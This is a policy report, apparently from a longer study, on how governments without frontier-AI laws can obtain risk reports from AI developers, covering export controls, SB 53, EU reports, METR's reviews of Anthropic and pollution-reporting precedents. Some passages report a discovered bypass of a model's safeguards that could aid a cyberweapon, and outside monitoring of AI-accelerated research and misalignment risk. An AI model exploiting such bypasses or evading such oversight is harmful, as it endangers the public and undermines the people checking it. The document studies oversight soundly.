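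A developer that declines to take part breaks no law in either country. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September and faced no penalty. The consequences are less certain in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order, S&P Global (2026) reported. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary but with mandatory implications.

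Voluntary testing also depends on who is in office. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so an administration could redirect it without Congress. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of running it after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post.

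### Public commitments

A government can also ask companies to make public promises. The Biden administration negotiated the first large set in July 2023 with seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and eight more joined that September. The Verge reported that the companies promised to test their systems internally and externally before release, protect the models' parameters from theft, and share information with governments, researchers and civil society about managing risks. By August 2024, 16 companies had signed, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

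In the July 2023 text, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety tests they had carried out. This was fairly close to a risk report, but the text set no deadline or format and applied only to models more powerful than the best at the time. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

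The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, focus more on each company's safety framework than on individual models. Each signatory promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish this framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The first 16 signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments covered developers that no American law could easily bind.

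The Seoul text lets companies leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should still share them with trusted parties, including their "home governments". For Larch's developer, that would mean the United States. Britain or Australia could ask for the same details, but the promise doesn't clearly entitle them to an answer.

Neither text provides for inspections. A company that keeps its promises protects its reputation and may persuade legislators not to regulate it. In the United States, a regulator might argue that a company deceived consumers by breaking a promise, but the promise would have to be precise enough for a court to find that the company had broken it. Judging how well companies have kept these promises requires comparing the texts with what the companies later published.

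President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is the latest set of voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the one-page document: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both the team and the auditor (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The signatories accept only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

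On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for adopting minimum standards for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same January date. These deadlines let outsiders tell whether a company is late. But under the accord the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so officials would have to ask to see them.

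### Comply, explain or be named

A comply-or-explain code is firmer than a promise. The government sets out what it expects, and each company either does it or publishes its reasons for doing something else. Britain has applied its corporate governance code to listed companies this way since the 1990s. A company may depart from the code, for example by letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive, but it must tell its shareholders why.

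A code for AI might ask for the full risk report two weeks before release. Larch's developer could send it on 7 June, or announce that it would send it on 21 June because the outside evaluators had finished late. Officials could decide whether the reason was good, and change the code if many developers gave the same one. Letting developers explain departures from the code suits a young field because a company with a better method can use it openly instead of pretending to follow the official one.

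The corporate code works partly because the financial regulator's listing rules require companies to explain any departure from it. A government with no AI law can't require even an explanation. Britain came close to such a code in October 2023, when it published a list of nine safety practices and asked the leading developers to set out their policies on them before the Bletchley summit. Several did, but if one had ignored the request, the government could only have pointed that out.

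A government can publicly name developers that refuse to have their models tested. In May 2024, responding to suggestions that some developers had denied AISI access to their models, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the next government to name any developer that refused testing before release and to publish the reason, UKAuthority reported. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, pointed out that the companies had agreed at Bletchley to submit their models.

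Publicly naming developers that avoid the test costs almost nothing and needs no new powers. It would work best on a company that sells to banks, hospitals or other cautious customers, who might ask why it did so. It would have less effect on a developer that gives its model away or has few customers in the country. A company that officials have criticized in public may also cooperate less next time. Officials can reduce this risk by announcing the rule beforehand and applying it to every developer, so that no company seems singled out.

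A register of refusals works best if developers also promise to tell officials when training ends. If AISI learned about Larch only on 21 June, it couldn't have named the developer before the release. The published reasons for refusing matter too, since they distinguish a developer that refused because AISI wanted six weeks from one that objects to any government testing.

### Technical standards

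A technical standard describes how to do something in enough detail that different companies can do it the same way. A standard for risk reports could specify which tests to run, what counts as a failure and what format to use. Readers could then compare the results of two developers who each claim that their model gives little help with pathogens.

A government can start setting standards for AI developers without a statute. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and the British government's voluntary code on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, became the basis for a European standard. Standards are not binding by themselves, so a developer that ignores one may lose business, but officials can do nothing about it. Developers follow standards because customers ask them to, because insurers offer better terms, or because a court might treat compliance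 as evidence of reasonable care.

Who writes the standard also matters. The companies in Trump's accord plan to meet regularly to set standards themselves. They know the technology best, but they could agree on tests their models already pass. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may also raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Officials can reduce both problems by chairing the process and inviting outside scientists, though a standard takes longer to write with more people involved.

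### Conditions on government purchases

A government can refuse to buy from a developer that won't report its risks. It can write the reporting duty into the contract, then withhold payment or end the contract if the developer doesn't comply. This makes purchasing one of the few options that give the government an ordinary legal remedy. According to EY, a compulsory review before release in the United States would probably require an act of Congress, except where it concerns procurement policy.

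The pressure this creates depends on the size of the purchase relative to the developer's revenue. A contract with the British health service worth $50 million a year would be 5% of revenue if Larch's developer earned $1 billion a year, but only 0.5% if it earned $10 billion, in which case it might turn the contract down. Several ministries or governments could ask for more if they used the same clause. But procurement rules often require conditions to relate to the purchase, so a hospital could more easily demand a report on the model it was buying than on an unreleased one.

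Officials can also use purchasing to push for weaker safeguards, as the US Department of Defense has shown. Anthropic refused to relax its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Trump and his defense secretary set a six-month period for the government to stop using its tools. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic went to court instead of giving way, so even one of the world's largest buyers couldn't quickly get what it wanted. A purchasing rule requiring every supplier to publish the same kind of report would be harder to abuse than a decision about one company.

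### Conditions on data centers and training

A large training run needs land, electricity and permission to build. A government can grant these on the condition that the developer gives its agencies early access to the model. The developer complies because it wants the site, and if it refuses, the government can give the power supply to someone else.

In September 2026, Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said Australia lacked an "early warning system" for AI threats like the one it has for cyber threats (Xinhua, *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats*, 2026). In October, a parliamentary committee proposed requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the directorate early access to them, UA.News reported. The committee kept the proposal in its final report, but the duties the government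 announced on 10 November don't include it.

The proposal's weakness is that it would give Australia early warning only about companies that train models there, and a strict condition might lead them to train elsewhere. Larch's developer trained it in the United States, so the Australian condition wouldn't apply, even if millions of Australians used the model. Many developers also rent computing power, so a government would have to require data center owners to pass the condition on to their tenants.

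The government also has more bargaining power before construction starts, when the developer still needs a permit. Once the developer has spent billions on the building, officials may hesitate to close the site and lose the jobs. A written investment agreement with penalties would help, and a government could sign one without new legislation. A general licensing system for data centers, which the Australian committee also recommends, is a much larger undertaking. Piper Alderman notes that the committee hasn't settled who would need a license or who would issue it.

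### How the United States suspended two models

None of these options would let officials block Larch's release on 20 June if its developer insisted on going ahead. To block a release, a government without a frontier AI law needs an existing legal power, and the United States found one in its export controls.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company blocked everyone's access that night because it couldn't reliably determine users' nationalities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

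The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce had often used these letters to stop companies from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this was the first time the department had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

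The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. It added that the US government, AISI and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. This voluntary testing hadn't produced a shared view of how much risk was acceptable.

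On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department used export control law, which doesn't require developers to report a model's risks before release, to obtain promises of information that no statute required.

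The episode probably made other companies more cooperative. OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable never receives its parameters or code. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, so it would have had to argue that an answer from a model is different. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted nearly all foreigners. Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible, but notes that the House had passed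 a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it. A customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

The letter went through few internal checks. Kessler told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed it and that the rules didn't require them to. When asked who had assessed the model, he named CAISI. Developers may now share less with CAISI because they fear that doing so could lead to an order against them. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

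The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls also need a physical chokepoint to work, such as a shipment that officials can track by its serial number. Anthropic could switch off the servers that ran Fable, but nobody could have done the same for an open-weight model.

### Reports under older American laws

The United States has also used an existing law to require reports without a new vote in Congress. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of their red-team tests.

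Biden's order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. When a president creates a duty by executive order, the next president can end it the same way. Trump's own framework of June 2026 closely resembles Biden's but is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Securities law is more durable, but it covers risks to investors rather than to the public. Companies that list their shares in the United States must describe the main risks to their business in regular filings, and they can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. A developer with no publicly traded securities generally has no such duty. Even a listed developer usually describes these risks for the whole company, so Larch's developer might warn that "misuse of our models could harm our reputation"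 without mentioning Larch. In 2025, an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, but officials would learn little about any one model from this.

### What British ministers could use

In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what it could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model if AISI judged that the model posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In his reply, published by UK Parliament, Narayan named no power to do either. He said that laws for particular sectors allow the government to act on serious risks, and gave two examples.

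The Procurement Act 2023 can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. If AISI found that the model Larch could help someone make a nerve agent, ministers could use the act to stop a government department from buying it, but the developer could still release it and anyone else in Britain could subscribe. Legislation on high-risk chemical and biological incidents can restrict dangerous materials and punish people who misuse them. That might stop an attacker after Larch had given its advice, but it wouldn't prevent the model's release.

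Britain has broader powers that Narayan didn't mention. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. But the emergency must have happened or be about to happen, the regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament can end them sooner. Ministers didn't use these powers even in the Covid pandemic, and a disputed forecast about an unreleased model would be a difficult first case. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or impose conditions on the purchase of AI companies, but a company's release of its own model doesn't involve such a purchase.

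The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would offer a partial route by extending Britain's security rules for essential services to more of their digital suppliers, including large data centers, and requiring an initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to compare the bill's protections with the evidence it hears about companies' safety testing and incident reporting.

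Amending the bill would still be legislating, although it would be faster than introducing a new one. The bill is also about cybersecurity, so the inspection powers that ministers want to add would let officials examine whether Larch might break into a hospital's network, but would give them a weaker case for demanding its biology results. To turn the bill into a law on risk reports, Parliament would have to add a duty to report before release and extend the bill to other kinds of harm.

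### A bill held in reserve

A government that isn't ready to legislate can still draft a short bill, let a parliamentary committee examine it, and announce what would make ministers introduce it. The Commons science committee made a similar suggestion in 2024, when it said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

Drafting a bill in advance can save time in a crisis. British officials had prepared a bill for an influenza pandemic years before Covid arrived, and it became a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. An AI bill written from scratch during a crisis would probably take longer or contain more mistakes.

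The condition for introducing the bill matters more than the draft itself. Outsiders have to be able to tell whether it has been met without information that only developers have. A condition such as "if voluntary cooperation proves inadequate" would let ministers wait indefinitely. They could say that they will introduce the bill if a leading developer releases a model in Britain without giving AISI at least 20 working days to test it. If Larch then came out on 21 June and AISI had received it on 14 June, everyone would know that the condition had been met.

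Ministers could also set a deadline by promising to introduce the bill if the G20 hasn't agreed on a reporting standard by the end of its November 2027 summit. This would stop the negotiations from delaying a law indefinitely. A serious incident is a worse trigger on its own, because someone has to be harmed first.

Until the trigger occurs, the bill works as a threat. Developers know what they would face and can avoid it by cooperating, much as Kessler's reference to his "tools" encourages them to use the American framework. But the British threat would have published terms and apply to every company. Ministers could still ignore their own trigger, and Parliament could reject or rewrite the bill. Companies might therefore not take the threat seriously if the government has a small majority or fears a dispute with Washington.

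| Option | Speed | Coverage | Enforceability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access agreement | Weeks to months | Developers that agree | None, unless officials have other powers to threaten | Either side can usually leave |
| Public commitments | Weeks to months | Signatories, including foreign ones | Mostly reputation | Companies can drop them; governments can stop asking |
| Comply-or-explain code | Months | Any developer that responds | Reputation; no duty to explain without a law | Easy to revise |
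| Naming refusals | Days, once officials know of a refusal | Developers with customers or reputations to lose | Publicity only | Officials can correct a notice but not undo the damage |
| Technical standards | Often years | Anyone who adopts them | Through customers, insurers and courts | Slow to revise |
| Purchasing conditions | Months, as contracts come up | Suppliers to government | Contract law | Changes with each new contract |
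| Data center and training conditions | Months, if in an agreement; longer for licensing | Models trained in the country | Strong before construction, weaker afterward | Hard to change during an agreement |
| US export controls | Hours | Models under US jurisdiction, but not copies already released | Legal penalties, though courts might reject the use | Withdrawn after 18 days in 2026 |
| Existing UK powers | Varies | Public purchases, company takeovers and emergencies | Strong within those limits | Varies; emergency rules lapse after 30 days |
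| Reserve bill | Months to draft, then possibly days or weeks to pass | Whatever the bill defines | None until it passes, apart from the threat | Easy to change before it passes |

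## Whether developers report more fully when the law requires it

Frontier developers had been making public promises about reporting for about two and a half years when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Researchers compared those promises with what the companies published, and the results are a baseline for judging whether developers report more fully under a law.

### Reporting under voluntary commitments

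*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

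A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. A company that guarded its parameters well but kept quiet about it would also score zero, and it might have a good reason, since details could help a thief. So the study shows how little companies told the public about their promises, but not how many they broke.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because they gave companies until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one. At least four of the first 16 signatories had therefore still not done so ten months after the deadline.

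Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, then graded the 12 frameworks. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and scored each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

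| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The table suggests that a legal duty could achieve most in governance, where improvement needs no scientific breakthrough and the companies' best practices, taken together, already score 75%. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A legislature could require every company to name such an officer and describe its internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices score only 39%, so a law that demanded more might mostly produce longer descriptions of methods that don't work well yet.

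Much of the wording in the companies' frameworks was too loose to check. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework. Some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

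Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grades have limits. They graded documents rather than conduct, and checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. They also accept that low scores may be natural in a field far younger than aviation. The grades are most useful as a baseline, because the researchers finished them just before SB 53 took effect and published their criteria in enough detail for others to repeat the grading.

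The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index also gives no sign that voluntary reporting was steadily improving. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. These results fit the "systemic opacity in key areas" that Bommasani and colleagues had described six months earlier. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which had new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also covers subjects, such as training data, that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

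### Late, thin and missing system cards

In 2025, three leading developers released models without publishing a full safety document on the day of release, although all three had signed the Seoul commitments.

| Model | Public release in 2025 | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | A system card on 25 February, when more subscribers got access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | A short model card on 16 April |
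| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | A model card in August, about six weeks later |

The companies had explanations for some of these. Google had labelled the March version of Gemini experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own card. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, because the Seoul text sets no date for publishing test results on an individual model.

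SB 53 would settle some of these disputes. A large developer that released a frontier model in California today and published the card three weeks later would break the law. Labeling the model "experimental" probably wouldn't excuse the developer if the public could use it, though a company might try to rely on the exemption for models shared mainly for evaluation. GPT-4.1 is a harder case because SB 53 wouldn't require a report if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders couldn't check that figure unless OpenAI disclosed it.

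A developer can also change a promise before it falls due. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for very dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the fourth level was still undefined. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the old policy in October 2024, and later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching that level, and the new policy didn't set these out in detail.

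Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but Obsolete noted that the main list of revisions didn't mention it. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish its reasons for the change within 30 days. That would have made the change easier to find, but Anthropic could still have made it.

### SB 53's first year

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its existing safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a separate voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, says that Anthropic was the first company to do this. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker than the voluntary policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei answered Calvin's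 wider criticisms of Anthropic by listing the company's good decisions, including SB 53.

If Calvin is right about the contents, the threat of fines may have led Anthropic to keep its most demanding promises out of its compliance framework, as critics of disclosure would expect. Larch's developer, for example, could promise in a voluntary policy to stop using the model internally after a failed test, but commit in its compliance framework only to consider the result. The attorney general could then enforce only the weaker promise, even though readers would see the stronger one. A more charitable explanation is that a company might separate the two so that it can keep experimenting with its own policy without asking lawyers about every revision.

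The first widely reported allegation of a breach came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cyber capability, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protections against misalignment at that level. OpenAI said that those protections were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It said it was confident it had complied, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

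The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI had promised, rather than what it did. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues pointed out that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A court could settle this, but only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether a complaint like this one has been rejected or is still open.

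Even so, the allegation meant that OpenAI had to defend a particular sentence of its framework as a legal obligation, which the Seoul commitments couldn't have required. OpenAI now has a reason to write the next version more clearly, which it could do by making the promise more precise or by promising less.

SB 53 deliberately keeps much of the other material from the public. The summaries of internal-use risks are confidential, and the state's first yearly report on incidents, due in January 2027, won't identify companies. The published frameworks and transparency reports are therefore the only SB 53 documents that outsiders can grade company by company.

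### The EU's confidential reports

Outsiders can see even less of what developers report in Europe, because the full Model Reports go to the AI Office and companies publish summaries only in some cases. A comparison of published documents would therefore miss most of what European law has produced so far. The EU's requirements for new models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring them. Companies with models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

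The AI Office, however, has the reports it needs for an unusually good comparison. Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers that followed the code had to send it reports but could not be fined. They still have to send the same reports, but the Commission can now fine them. If the later reports contained more bad news, or fuller accounts of how a safeguard could fail, the threat of a fine would be a plausible reason. Officials could publish the results as averages without revealing any company's secrets. But enforcement has lasted only four months, and a developer may release just one or two major models in that time.

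### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

Outsiders usually cannot see the difference between what a company knows and what it reports publicly. In 2026, an outside group measured part of that difference at Anthropic.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far more detailed than the summaries that SB 53 requires. It covers a model that the company was using internally but hadn't released, lists the limitations of its own arguments, and includes a review of the risk assessment that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger at ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was impressed by how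 much alarming information the company had disclosed without having to.

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the same report. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models.

One of the subjects was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate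 was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

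The estimated speed-up of 1.97 was below the threshold of two, so the public sentence was accurate as a best estimate. But it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about whether the true speed-up exceeded it. A ban on false statements would do little about an omission like this. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would have to show that the omitted uncertainty mattered even though METR thought the risk was low.

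A law requiring only publication might not have given readers more information in this episode, since Anthropic did publish. METR found the difference because it could compare the published text with the private one. A regulator that received only the public version would have had no reason to ask about a difference.

### What METR couldn't tell the public

METR also carried out a much larger investigation over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, training data on several internal measures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,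 but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, Rodriguez writes, but the public version omits most of the reasoning behind that number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the public version also omits the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.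 Readers can therefore see roughly where material was removed, but have to trust METR about what it contained.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the redacted passages.

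A disclosure law wouldn't necessarily remove this difficulty. SB 53 also allows redactions, although the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU's arrangement handles this better because the AI Office receives nearly everything, even when the public doesn't.

Anthropic's heavy redactions were on the subject from which competitors stood to learn most, and it hasn't redacted every review so heavily. In an October review of a different part of the August report, on misaligned models, METR's reviewers made no redactions at Anthropic's request. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have vetoed the whole review, but that it suggested only minor changes and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot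 study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

Outside review can also improve the developer's own report. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The second reflected changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. For an earlier pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR (2025) both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could judge what the public was missing. METR cautioned that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

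In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic had no legal duty to provide this access, which is more than SB 53 requires of anyone, and can presumably end it without breaking a law.

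METR found the understatement because Anthropic gave it access. A company that refused access would have avoided such a comparison, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic reports less honestly than its competitors. A government that wants fair results has good reason to require access from every developer.

### Pollution reports and the Toxics Release Inventory

Other industries have had compulsory reporting for much longer. The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories above a certain size must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The inventory is a close precedent for a disclosure-only law because it sets no limit on the releases.

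The US Toxics Release Inventory clearly got companies to report, since nothing comparable had existed before. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that listed companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than other companies in their industries did. Nationally, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by more than 40% in about a decade.

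But those figures come from the companies themselves and are often estimates rather than measurements. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from the agency's air monitors, which didn't always show the large drops that companies reported. For lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, the reported numbers also departed from the pattern that the first digits of genuine measurements tend to follow, which suggested that some plants hadn't reported accurately.

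The law got companies to report, but it took independent measurements to find out whether the reports were right. AI developers' reports are harder to check. A factory reports pounds of lead, and anyone with the right instrument can check the air outside. The risk that Larch will help someone make a pathogen has no comparable unit, and nobody can measure it without access to the model. Evaluators such as METR and AISI come closest to providing independent measurements, but at present they mostly work where developers let them.

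### Voluntary safety in the chemical industry

Legal requirements can be compared with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. The industry's main American trade association adopted it in 1988, also in response to Bhopal, and required its members to sign up to principles on safety and pollution. In the early years, the programme had no outside inspections, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

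*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution no faster than the other companies, and there was some evidence that they were slower. This may have been because companies with stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to allow for this by comparing similar plants, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

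The Seoul commitments resemble early Responsible Care, with general promises, no inspections and no penalties. They may not work as badly, because a few AI companies are under much closer scrutiny than thousands of chemical plants were, and some signatories have published frameworks that took real effort. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a separate law had made members and non-members report the same numbers, and no law yet gives them comparable numbers for AI.

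### Why mandated disclosure often fails

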